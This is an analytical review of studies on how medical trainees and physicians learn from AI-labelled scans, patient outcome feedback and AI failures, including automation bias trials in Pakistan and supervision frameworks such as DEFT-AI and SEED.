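A clinician who works through 20 cases in a row will learn something even without an instructor. If each scan comes with an AI's reading, she may learn to recognise what the AI identifies. If she gets outcome feedback, meaning information about what happened to each patient after her decision, she may learn which treatments work and how good the AI's advice was. If she sees the AI fail, she may learn to check its advice. A course can combine AI-labelled examples, patient outcomes and AI failures, but researchers have mostly tested them separately, and clinicians don't always learn from them what an instructor would want.

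### Learning from scans that an AI has labelled

*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 576 medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China, all new to reading scans. After a one-hour lecture, the trainees watched a 25-minute video workshop in which an instructor went through ten real lung CT scans. They then judged 30 new scans, half showing cancer and half showing benign nodules. Tissue examination after surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years without significant change had confirmed the benign nodules.

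The first experiment, with 336 trainees, varied when trainees saw the AI's output. In one version of the workshop, a green outline marked each nodule, and the screen showed the probability of cancer and seven other details, such as the nodule's volume and density. The other version used the same scans without AI output. Half of each group then saw the AI's output for the 30 test scans, with a warning that it was not always correct. The AI alone got 25 of the 30 right (83.3%) when a probability of 50% or more counted as a diagnosis of cancer. The error counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and share of cancers detected.

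| When trainees had AI | Accuracy | Cancers missed (of 15) | False alarms (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Test scans only | 75.5% | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Both | 81.3% | 2.5 | 3.1 |

Trainees who saw AI output in the workshop were 3.2 percentage points more accurate on the later, unaided scans than those who never had it (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3). That is about one more correct scan in 30. AI during the test raised accuracy by 7.7 points, and AI in both phases raised it by 13.5. Even the best group did slightly worse than a trainee who copied the AI's verdict on every scan.

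Trainees who had AI only for the test scans missed more cancers than those who never had it, though they raised fewer than half as many false alarms. A hospital that considers a missed cancer more than about three times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the readers who never had AI, even though they were less accurate. Trainees who had AI in both phases missed clearly fewer cancers than those who had it only for the test, but the difference between them and trainees who never had AI could be due to chance.

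In the second experiment, He and colleagues tested how trainees performed after losing the AI. They divided another 240 trainees into three groups, all of which read the last 15 test scans without AI. The group that had never had AI scored 77.8% on those scans. The group that had trained without AI but had its full output for the first 15 test scans scored 87.7%. The group that had seen only the outline and the probability, during the workshop, scored 82.4%. Trainees who lost AI partway through the test also had a cancer detection rate 10.3 percentage points higher than those who never had it. It isn't clear why trainees missed more cancers with AI during the test in the first experiment, but fewer after it was removed in the second.

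This result is encouraging because people sometimes learn less when AI does the work. He and colleagues cite a study in which GPT gave students complete solutions to mathematics problems, and the students did worse after losing access to it. They suggest that their trainees kept learning because the scan stayed in view beside the AI's output, and because the top 3% won a cash prize. The experiments were short, so they can't show whether months of AI use weaken skills.

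The comparison also gave the AI an advantage. Trainees in the control group read their first 15 scans without feedback, while the AI group had labels that were right on about five scans in six. Neither experiment tested whether AI labels teach more than an instructor who uses tissue results to reveal the true diagnosis after each scan. No group studied the workshop scans with a radiologist's outlines and measurements, so the benefit may come from well-annotated examples, whether a radiologist or an AI annotates them.

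A smaller trial spread the practice over four weeks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education*, randomly assigned 12 junior radiologists and 12 trainees to practise detecting cleft lip and palate in fetal ultrasound images, with or without AI. Both groups practised on 20 cases a week, and the AI group also saw labels for the views, boxes around the relevant structures and a suggested diagnosis. After each week's practice, everyone took an exam with the same 200 cases and 100 new ones.

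On the new cases, junior radiologists who had practised with AI were right 97.1% of the time, compared with 95.8% for those who had practised without it (p = 0.01). Trainees scored 90.9% after practising with AI and 89.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gaps were wider on the repeated cases, where radiologists' average sensitivity ranged from 86% to 90% across the four exams with AI training and from 77% to 83% without it. However, by the last exam they were seeing the same images for the fourth time.

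These figures are very uncertain because each group had only six people. The AI was right more than 99% of the time in a test on other cases, so the pilot also offered little practice in rejecting advice. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, three junior radiologists followed 9.8% of the AI's mistakes, but that test did not compare trained and untrained groups.

### Did practice with AI improve overriding?

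He and colleagues conclude that the AI workshop made novices better at judging when to follow or override the AI. They compared the two groups that had AI for the test scans. Only one of these groups had also seen AI in the workshop. Their figures include both accuracies from the earlier formula, a when the advice was right and r when it was wrong.

| | AI for test scans only | AI in workshop and test |
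|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right (25 scans) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (5 scans) | 66.7% | 65.5% |

The workshop raised a by about seven points and left r almost unchanged. Since the AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, the rise in a accounts for the entire 5.8-point difference in overall accuracy between the groups. These trainees did better because they accepted more of the correct advice, which is part of appropriate reliance, but their ability to override wrong advice hardly changed.

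The claim about overriding depends on a second analysis, which counted the AI as diagnosing cancer only if it gave a probability of at least 95%. By that standard, trainees from the AI workshop rejected wrong advice 81.2% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the others. But the higher cut-off also changes which advice counts as wrong. Suppose a scan shows a real cancer and the AI gives it an 80% probability. This is a correct diagnosis of cancer at the ordinary cut-off, but a wrong diagnosis of "benign" at the 95% cut-off. A trainee who reads "80%" and answers "cancer" then counts as having overridden the AI, although her answer agrees with its output.

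The supplementary tables confirm that the number of AI errors rises from five to 13 at the higher cut-off. The reported degrees of freedom are consistent with this, since 168 trainees judging 13 scans make 2,184 decisions, two more than the 2,182 degrees of freedom. Raising the cut-off can create a new error only when a scan shows a real cancer that the AI rated between 50% and 95%. At least eight of the 13 errors must therefore be cancers that the AI had rated more likely than not. The analysis mostly shows that the workshop helped trainees to recognise those cancers.

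The workshop may still have had some effect on overriding, because the confidence interval for the difference on the five ordinary errors runs from 7.6 points worse to 5.2 points better. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the test treats each trainee's five answers as independent and because five scans are a small sample of the ways an AI can fail.

In the second experiment, trainees who had AI for the first 15 test scans rejected 75.6% of its wrong verdicts and only 13.8% of its right ones. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent. But no other group had AI for those scans, so the figures don't show whether practice gave them that ability.

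He and colleagues also offer confidence ratings as evidence of learning. In the first experiment, the average gap between a trainee's confidence and her accuracy was 13.6 points for those who never had AI and 10.2 points for those who had it only in the workshop. But the workshop also raised accuracy by 3.2 points. If the trainees started out overconfident, that gain would explain most of the 3.4-point difference between the groups, even if the trainees understood their own limits no better.

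### When readers make the same mistakes

Hospitals sometimes ask a second or third reader to check a scan, which helps only if the readers make different mistakes. He and colleagues therefore measured how much the trainees' errors overlapped. For each scan that a trainee got wrong, they counted how many of the other 83 people in her group also got it wrong.

The average overlap was 47 among trainees who never had AI, 41 among those who had it only in the workshop, 26 among those who had it only for the test and 21 among those who had it in both phases. Some of this decline reflects fewer errors. If all scans were equally hard and everyone erred independently, the averages would be about 27, 24, 20 and 16. Overlap was therefore far above the expected level in both groups that read the test scans without AI, and much closer to it in both groups that had AI for the test.

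To see what this meant for group decisions, the researchers formed committees of three on a computer and took the majority answer.

| When trainees had AI | One reader | Majority of three | Cancers missed by the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 17.5% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 23.0% |
| Test scans only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 21.6% |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 9.1% |

Adding two more readers gained only two or three points when nobody had AI for the test, and more than seven points when everybody did. The benefit also lasted after trainees lost the AI. In the second experiment, their committees were right on 93.2% of the remaining scans, compared with 82.1% for committees that had never had AI.

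He and colleagues argue that AI in the workshop leads novices to approach scans the same way. The evidence for this is modest. Committees whose members had AI only in the workshop fell 6.4 points short of what they would have scored if their members' errors had been independent, compared with 5.1 points for committees whose members never had AI. Real committees would also discuss the scans. Still, an instructor who wants useful second opinions could give different learners different example cases, although this approach was not tested in these experiments.

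### Learning the AI's mistakes

People who learn from an AI's labels may also learn its errors. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, using a task of classifying tissue samples by the colour of most of their cells. The AI was wrong about every sample with 40% of its cells in one particular colour and 60% in the other, and right about all the rest.

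In one experiment with 199 online volunteers, people with AI misclassified 35% of the type of sample that the AI got wrong, compared with 6% for people without it. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without AI. People who had used the AI still misclassified 18% of that type, compared with 5% for the others. They also tended to follow the AI's error on new samples with equal numbers of each colour, which the classification rule didn't cover. On average, they put 2.9 of these five samples in the category that the AI's error favoured, compared with 2.2 for people who had never had AI.

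A further experiment with 197 volunteers found that practising without AI first did not protect people from its mistakes. Those who started without AI misclassified 7% of the critical samples, then 37% once the AI advised them. Those who started with AI misclassified 37% while they had it and 33% afterwards, even though the screen showed that it was off. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

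Longer exposure to the AI seems to have increased errors. In both experiments, people who started with AI made more errors on the critical samples in the second half of the AI phase than in the first. Vicente and Matute suggest that the errors persisted after the AI phase either because people needed time to return to careful work or because they had learned a new rule from the AI. The errors also spread to samples with equal numbers of each colour, which a new rule explains more easily.

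These volunteers were not clinicians, and they faced no consequences for wrong answers. Their results also differ from the lung-scan results because they already had a rule that gave the right answer, so the AI could only mislead them. The medical trainees knew little about lung nodules, so an AI that was right 83% of the time could help them a lot. In both settings, people seem to have absorbed some of what the AI showed them.

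He and colleagues measured the mistakes trainees shared with one another but not the mistakes they shared with the AI, so trainees who became more accurate could also have learned to make some of the AI's mistakes. A follow-up study could test for this by including new scans that resemble the ones the AI got wrong.

### When patient outcomes seem to confirm a false label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that showing clinicians what happened to their patients may not protect them from an AI's errors. In their first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give an experimental drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician learned whether that patient had recovered.

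The labels were false, because the drug was equally effective in both groups: 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. Yet the physicians treated 89.3% of the "high sensitivity" patients and only 55.7% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates.

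The physicians' own choices made the labels look true. The overall recovery rate in each group was:

high sensitivity: 0.893 × 70% + 0.107 × 20% ≈ 65%

low sensitivity: 0.557 × 70% + 0.443 × 20% ≈ 48%

A physician who looked only at how many patients recovered would have seen the "high" group do better, as the AI predicted, but it did better because she had treated more of its patients. Similarly, a tool on a ward that labels some patients as unlikely to benefit from rehabilitation could look accurate if staff then offer those patients less of it.

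In the second experiment, with 118 different physicians, the drug had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug. The table shows what an average physician in each experiment would have seen.

| Label and decision | First experiment: patients | Recovered | Second experiment: patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity, treated | 26.8 | 18.8 | 23.5 | 16.4 |
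| High sensitivity, untreated | 3.2 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Low sensitivity, treated | 16.7 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 7.7 |
| Low sensitivity, untreated | 13.3 | 2.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

Unequal treatment can't explain the second result in the same way, because about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group regardless of how many the physician treated. Although the recovery rates didn't support the label, physicians rated the useless drug at 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group, when the correct answer was zero for both.

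Vinas and colleagues explain this as an illusion of causality, in which people believe that a treatment works because treatment and recovery often occur together. The average physician saw about 16 treated patients recover in the "high" group and about eight in the "low" group. Someone who counted only those recoveries, and not the recoveries among untreated patients, would think that the drug worked, and worked better in the "high" group. In line with this, physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the drug more highly. But the experiment can't rule out that the physicians believed the label from the start and paid little attention to the outcomes.

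Any one physician would have found it hard to disprove the labels in the first experiment. A physician who correctly compared only the treated patients would have had about 27 in one group and 17 in the other. The true recovery rate was 70% in both, but with so few patients, the rates she saw would differ by more than 14 points about a third of the time. But these chance differences would make each group look better equally often, so they can't explain why 105 physicians rated the drug 18.5 points higher, on average, for the "high" group.

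Some deference was reasonable. Nobody had told the physicians whether the AI was experimental or well tested, and doctors often have good reason to trust an established classification. The experiments also had no group that received labels from a human expert. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern among internet volunteers without describing the labels as AI-generated, so the problem may have more to do with receiving labels at all than with believing they come from an AI. In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this AI's reliability clearly affected how often they gave the drug.

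### Practising with an AI that fails

An obvious failure may teach more than a series of ambiguous outcomes. The best evidence comes from a study in which engineering students monitored a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and recommended a response. The students could check the aid's work by opening the gauges themselves.

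Bahner and colleagues warned all 24 students in their experiment that the aid could fail. During training, it failed to announce two of the ten faults for half of the students, and an experimenter told them how well they had detected faults. For the other students, it worked perfectly. Everyone then used the aid for 100 minutes. It announced the first nine faults correctly but did not announce the tenth.

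Of the students who had only been warned, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had therefore learned about as much from one failure on the job as the others had learned in training, but in a hospital, a patient could die because of that first failure.

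The training did not reduce commission errors. At the end of the session, the aid reported a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted that diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. Both groups had been opening about 60% of the gauges they needed to check each diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that used false diagnoses in training instead. Those students later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the gauges more closely when the aid reported no fault. The benefit again seems to have been specific to the kind of failure the students had met, which is a reason to mix kinds of error in a practice set.

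More thorough checking does not always prevent a wrong decision, but Reichenbach and colleagues found fewer errors among students who had already seen the aid give a false diagnosis. Half of their 88 students saw one at the start of the session. When the aid gave another false diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen one before.

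The protection may not last. When students saw only five correct diagnoses between the failures, none of the 22 with earlier experience accepted the second false diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 without it. When they saw 20, two of 22 with earlier experience accepted it, compared with three of 22 without. These numbers are too small to show that the effect fades, but fading would matter in a hospital, where a tool could easily give thousands of correct recommendations between errors.

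Of the 11 students who accepted the final false diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked without properly taking in what they saw. An instructor who recorded only whether a learner had opened the examination note would miss this kind of error, so it would be better to ask the learner what the note said and what it implied.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. That fits these experiments if "simple practice" means using an aid that works, since a reliable aid gives people little reason to check it. Seeing an aid fail is not enough by itself either. Most volunteers in the last tissue-sample experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes, but many kept repeating the AI's mistakes. One difference is that Bahner's students got feedback on their performance, while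 nobody told the volunteers which of the AI's answers were wrong.

The students in Bahner's and Reichenbach's studies had also spent hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid. A resident who can't yet read a mammogram may come to distrust all of an AI's advice after it fails.

### What feedback should show

The trainees and volunteers who adopted an AI's labels had no independent answers to check those labels against. Showing learners a tissue result after each scan would let them check the AI's labels and learn only from the correct ones.

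Feedback should also group the AI's errors by type. In the first tissue-sample experiment with an unaided second phase, the AI was right on 50 of 60 samples, which would look respectable on a summary screen. But it got all ten samples of one kind wrong and the other 50 right. A learner who saw this pattern would know when to ignore the AI. For the 20 emergency cases, the equivalent would be a list showing that two of the tool's errors depended on information it never received: the examination note in case 4 and the medication list in case 12.

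When the AI gives no alert, learners may not realise that there was anything to notice. The instructor should therefore include these cases in the feedback and say in which ones the lack of an alert was correct. Otherwise, a learner who missed a case of sepsis because the tool reported nothing might finish the session believing that she and the tool had both done well.

For treatment decisions, the most useful addition is the outcome of the option the learner did not choose. The designer of an invented case can write both outcomes in advance. In the first drug experiment, a physician who saw both outcomes for every patient would have found that about 21 of 30 patients in each group recovered with the drug and about six of 30 without it, so her own choices could not have made one group look more sensitive to the drug. In the second, she would have seen 21 recoveries with the drug and 21 without,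 showing that both the label and the drug were worthless.

The physicians might still have misjudged evidence shown one patient at a time, so the totals should also appear side by side. A simple way to test this would be to repeat the drug task with three groups. One would see only the outcome of each decision, as before, another would see both outcomes for each patient, and a third would see both outcomes and the totals. If the third group still rated the drug higher for "high sensitivity" patients, missing information would not be the main problem.

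For real patients, nobody knows what the treatment they didn't receive would have done. An instructor could use an expert panel's rating of each option, as in the sepsis cases, or the results of a clinical trial. The instructor could also choose the treatments for the learner during part of the exercise. If the learner had to treat 15 patients in each group of 30 and leave 15 untreated, she would expect to see about 10 or 11 recoveries among the treated and three among the untreated, however the AI had labeled them.

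Feedback must also help learners tell a bad decision from bad luck. In the first experiment, three in ten patients did not recover even when given an effective drug. A learner who saw a treated patient get worse might wrongly conclude that she should have withheld the drug. Showing her the odds at the time of the decision, as well as the result, would make this mistake less likely.

The option not chosen also matters when the AI is right. In the clot case, a learner who prescribed only antibiotics could read that the woman collapsed the next morning and that a scan would have found the clot in time. In the matching case with the old knee injury, a learner who rejected the pneumonia diagnosis and treated a clot instead could read that the patient bled from an unnecessary blood thinner while her infection got worse.

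## Courses, prompts and discussion around the case

A resident can learn from written feedback that the breathless woman had a clot and that the AI tool had no information about her leg. An instructor can also add a course before the cases, a prompt during them or a debriefing afterwards. A course should give learners knowledge they can use in any later case. A prompt, such as a warning light beside the advice, may help only while it is on the screen. In a debriefing, the instructor can find out why a learner made a particular mistake.

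Researchers in Lahore, Pakistan, have run three randomized trials relevant to courses and prompts. Every participant in all three had already taken a course on using language models.

### What physicians do after an AI course

The researchers first tested how much a language model helps physicians who have learned to use one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 60 licensed physicians had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4o. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), called for at least ten hours of training in writing prompts and evaluating the model's output. LUMS, the Lahore university behind the trials, says participants had 20 hours.

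The 58 physicians who finished were scored on their diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and their next steps. Those with the language model averaged 71.4%, and those without it averaged 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so on average the physicians would have done better by copying its answers. The course had not taught them to accept all of the model's good advice. They still outscored the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, says these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the model seems to have missed, much like the swollen calf. But some of these higher scores are probably due to chance, because a weaker performer will sometimes score higher on a single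 case.

The course may have contributed to the 27.5-point gain in Pakistan, but comparing that trial with an earlier American one can't show by how much, because the doctors and models were different. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported almost no gain in a trial without such a course. Physicians in that trial scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to Sánchez. Physicians with a language model did about equally well in the two countries, but those without one scored 74% in the United States and 42.6% in Pakistan, so the American physicians had less to gain.

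The second trial tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. Both groups were meant to see the same six patients in random order, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025). MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* states that the researchers intended the errors to be subtle but recognisable to trained doctors.

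| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the harm in the altered cases, because half of the cases had no seeded error. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 points on the top diagnosis. The loss was probably larger among physicians who looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% never saw the errors, the 28-point average loss would be about 40 points among those who did.

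The trial doesn't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice, because everyone had access to the model. In the altered cases, physicians in the second group also did not get the correct advice that the first group received. If correct advice helps about as much as the model did in the first trial, its absence would account for nearly all of the 28 points, and these physicians would have done about as well without AI. In Jabbour's experiment, which included cases without AI, clinicians did worse with biased advice than with no advice.

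The two Pakistani trials can be compared only roughly, partly because their scoring plans differed. The first trial's registration gave at most 2 points for the final diagnosis, about 9% of the total. The second trial's record gave up to 18 points, which would be about 60% of the total if its other marks matched those registered for the third trial. A physician who reasoned well but chose the wrong final diagnosis would therefore lose far more marks under the second trial's plan.

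*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* attributes the loss to automation bias, though a wrong suggestion from a colleague might have caused a similar loss. The course did not eliminate the harm, but it may have reduced it. Without the course, physicians might have lost, say, 45 points in the altered cases instead of 28, or they might have lost the same 28. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities because it included no physicians who had not taken the course.

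To measure the effect of the course, researchers would need to split physicians with and without the course into groups that receive either error-free or flawed advice, making four groups in all. The course's effect on harm would be the difference between the points that trained and untrained physicians lose to flawed advice. Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one with 44 physicians, where the margin of error on a single loss was about 6 points. With 88 physicians in four groups, the margin on the difference between two losses would be about 8 points. If untrained physicians lost 21 points on the six-case average and trained ones lost 14, the trial would need roughly 240 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting that 7-point benefit. Scoring the altered cases separately would help, because the clean cases dilute the effect.

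Studies that test people before and after a course don't isolate what the course taught them. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners*, general practitioners and internists took a tailored course and then scored higher on clinical scenarios with AI help than they had without AI before the course. The improvement combines what they learned with what the AI contributed. Participation was voluntary and the analysis included only people who finished both tests, so the participants may have been unusually keen on AI.

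*Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* (2026) describes a three-hour workshop in Taiwan that covered cognitive biases, prompt writing and ways of verifying an answer. In one module, students compared ChatGPT's output with clinical reference works. The 139 students who completed both questionnaires rated their own AI literacy clearly higher afterwards. The study had no comparison group and did not test the students' decisions.

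### Accuracy cues during the case

The third trial added help while physicians were making their decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. A random half of the physicians also saw two cues when they opened a recommendation: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, meant to set realistic expectations, and a rating of that recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light.

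The rating was an average from three language models of different families. According to Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the trial's registry record, a red light meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and an orange light meant that it was at or above that accuracy but below 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, a recommendation rated 60% would get a red light and one rated 92% an orange light. A green light meant that the average was 100%, but it still came with a caution.

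Physicians given the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three altered cases, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. But the overall score doesn't separate the gain from catching errors from the gain from accepting more of the right advice. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues. The general accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could make physicians more or less cautious, but only the light could indicate which recommendation to doubt.

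The third trial used a different model and different physicians from the second, so its results also don't show that the cues halved the second trial's 14-point loss. Nobody in the third trial received only error-free advice, so the trial did not measure how much harm remained.

The cues may work less well against errors that a model makes by itself. When a researcher inserts a mistake into ChatGPT's advice, the three other models will often rate it poorly. A mistake that ChatGPT makes itself can be harder to catch because the other models may make it too. In the clot case, all three might rate "pneumonia" highly if none of them had the note about the woman's leg, and the light would then be orange or green. A stricter test would use errors that ChatGPT made on its own and measure how often the light was green beside a wrong answer.

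When advice is wrong, a reassuring cue such as a citation could do more harm than no cue. Many readers take citations as a sign of reliability, and in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians were more willing to give up both right and wrong answers when the advice came with a supporting citation. The language model still raised their overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the sum of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance was 126% without a supporting citation and 112% with one, which suggests that physicians were less discerning when they saw a citation.

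A cue that works well during practice may not teach physicians to judge advice without it. A physician may learn to doubt advice only when a red light appears beside it, and her hospital's software may not have such a light. To test for learning, researchers could let one group practise with the cues and another without them, then give both groups new cases with no cues. An instructor could also phase out the cues during practice, for example by showing the light only after the learner has rated the advice herself. The learner could then compare her rating with the models' and look for anything she or they had missed, though this exercise is untested.

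### Student exercises with AI and other aids

Some schools already record how AI changes students' diagnoses. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students who had not begun their hospital placements. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, students worked through a diagnostic case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

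Of 185 students, 65 ranked the diagnoses more accurately after using the AI, 26 ranked them less accurately, and 94 showed no change in accuracy. The average improvement was statistically clear, but the study used only one case. It also had no group that ranked the diagnoses a second time without AI, so some students may have improved just by thinking again. The weakest students gained most, which would be partly expected even if the AI didn't especially help them, because students who rank poorly by bad luck tend to do better on a second attempt and those with a perfect first answer can't improve.

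Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than other students did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence reliably. The ratings don't quite show that, because they measured how much the AI influenced students, not whether students thought the influence was good. A student who drops the right diagnosis after reading the chatbot's answer is correct to rate it as influential. It would be more revealing to ask students, before they see the correct diagnosis, how likely it is that the AI improved their ranking. If the 26 gave the same estimate as the 65, students could not tell whether the AI had helped them.

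For teaching, the most useful product of this exercise is the list of individual changes. An instructor with an hour could start with the 26 students who got worse, check their records to see which diagnosis each one gave up, and ask what in the chatbot's answer persuaded them. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers hold debriefings alongside such cases, but they did not compare students with and without a debriefing.

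In another format, students solve the same case with different aids. In *Impact of Clinical Decision Support Systems on Medical Students’ Case-Solving Performance*, Montagna, Chiabrando and colleagues (2025) divided 16 senior students in Milan into three teams. One team could consult clinical guidelines, another the online reference UpToDate, and the third ChatGPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the study appeared. Each team submitted one answer to each of eight questions about an invented patient. Four doctors graded the answers without knowing which aid the team had used.

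| Aid | Students | Accuracy (out of 5) | Minutes used (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 6 | 4.0 | 41 |
| UpToDate | 5 | 3.3 | 45 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 5 | 3.7 | 38 |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant, but it isn't enough to rank the aids, because only one team used each aid and a single strong student could explain the difference. The case is still a good teaching exercise because a class can discuss how the teams' answers differ. For example, when asked which test results were abnormal, the ChatGPT team replied in two minutes and scored 2.3 for accuracy, while the other teams took three and five minutes and scored 4.3 and 4.0. An instructor could ask the ChatGPT team whether anyone had read the results before asking the chatbot.

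A chatbot may go along with the student's reasoning, as the models that Lopez and colleagues tested did. Montagna and colleagues suggest that this speeds up a student who starts in the right direction but can make a bad start worse. A guideline stays the same whatever the student believes. Learners could test whether a chatbot follows their reasoning by giving it the breathless woman's case twice, once with no opinion and once with "I think this is pneumonia," and comparing the answers.

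### How a supervisor can discuss AI use

Teachers also need a way to discuss AI advice that a learner brings to them at work. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, propose a method for this called DEFT-AI. They worry about three effects of leaving difficult thinking to AI. Doctors may lose skills (deskilling), trainees may never acquire them (never-skilling), or trainees may adopt the AI's errors as habits (mis-skilling). The volunteers who kept repeating an AI's mistakes after it was switched off are an example of mis-skilling.

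The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about AI use. If a resident has consulted a chatbot about the breathless woman, the conversation could go through these steps:

1. **Diagnosis.** The resident explains her own reasoning before she reveals what the AI said. In the version that Ethical Psychology (2026) adapts for psychologists, the supervisor then asks, "What prompts did you use with the AI?" and whether the output changed the trainee's thinking. The answer may show that the resident never mentioned the calf.
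2. **Evidence.** The supervisor asks which findings support or contradict the diagnosis, and how the resident checked the AI's answer. Rereading the chatbot's explanation would not count as a check, but examining the leg would.
3. **Feedback.** The resident says what she did well and what she would change, and the supervisor adds his own view of both her clinical reasoning and her use of the AI.
4. **Teaching.** The supervisor picks one thing to teach. It might be about clots, or about the way a chatbot's answer depends on what the user leaves out.
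5. **Recommendation.** They agree how she should use AI next time.

For the last step, Abdulnour and colleagues distinguish two ways of working with AI. A "centaur" divides the work with the AI. For example, a resident might make the diagnosis herself and use AI to draft the discharge letter. A "cyborg" goes back and forth with the AI throughout a task. A supervisor might recommend the centaur approach to a resident who can't yet judge the AI's diagnoses and the cyborg approach to one who can.

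Doctors and medical schools have begun to teach this way. *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*, from the University of California, San Francisco, presents the method as a resource for clinical teachers. In an interview with ReachMD (2026), Abdulnour says he opens a language model on his phone for each patient during intensive care rounds and discusses with the residents how to use it and where it can help with their blind spots. *From authoring to editing* raises the same three concerns about AI-written clinical notes and proposes exercises in which students look for errors in a note after a simulated consultation.

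Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, addresses the narrower situation in which the software's recommendation differs from the learner's conclusion. In one invented example, a student examines a 52-year-old woman with chest pain. The pain is sharp, changes with position and returns when he presses on her chest, and her ECG is normal. He wants to send her home with a follow-up appointment. Based on the complaint of chest pain, the software rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admission.

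Heslin's framework, SEED, has four stages. The teacher first brings out the disagreement by asking for both recommendations and the student's reasoning (surface). They then compare what the student and the software gave weight to, and what each might have missed (explore). Next they consider the student's confidence, the consequences of either choice and what would change the student's mind (evaluate). Finally, the student makes a decision, for which the clinician remains responsible, and works out how to record it, explain it to the patient and arrange follow-up (decide).

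Heslin doesn't say whether the student or the software is right, which makes the example useful for teaching. Her second example also shows why learners should question a precise number. A resident wants to treat a 68-year-old man's pneumonia at home, but an AI system recommends admission because it estimates a 23% chance that treatment at home will fail. That figure is of little use until the resident also knows the chance that treatment in hospital will fail. Admission would prevent about two failures in every 100 such patients if that chance were 21%, but 15 if it were 8%.

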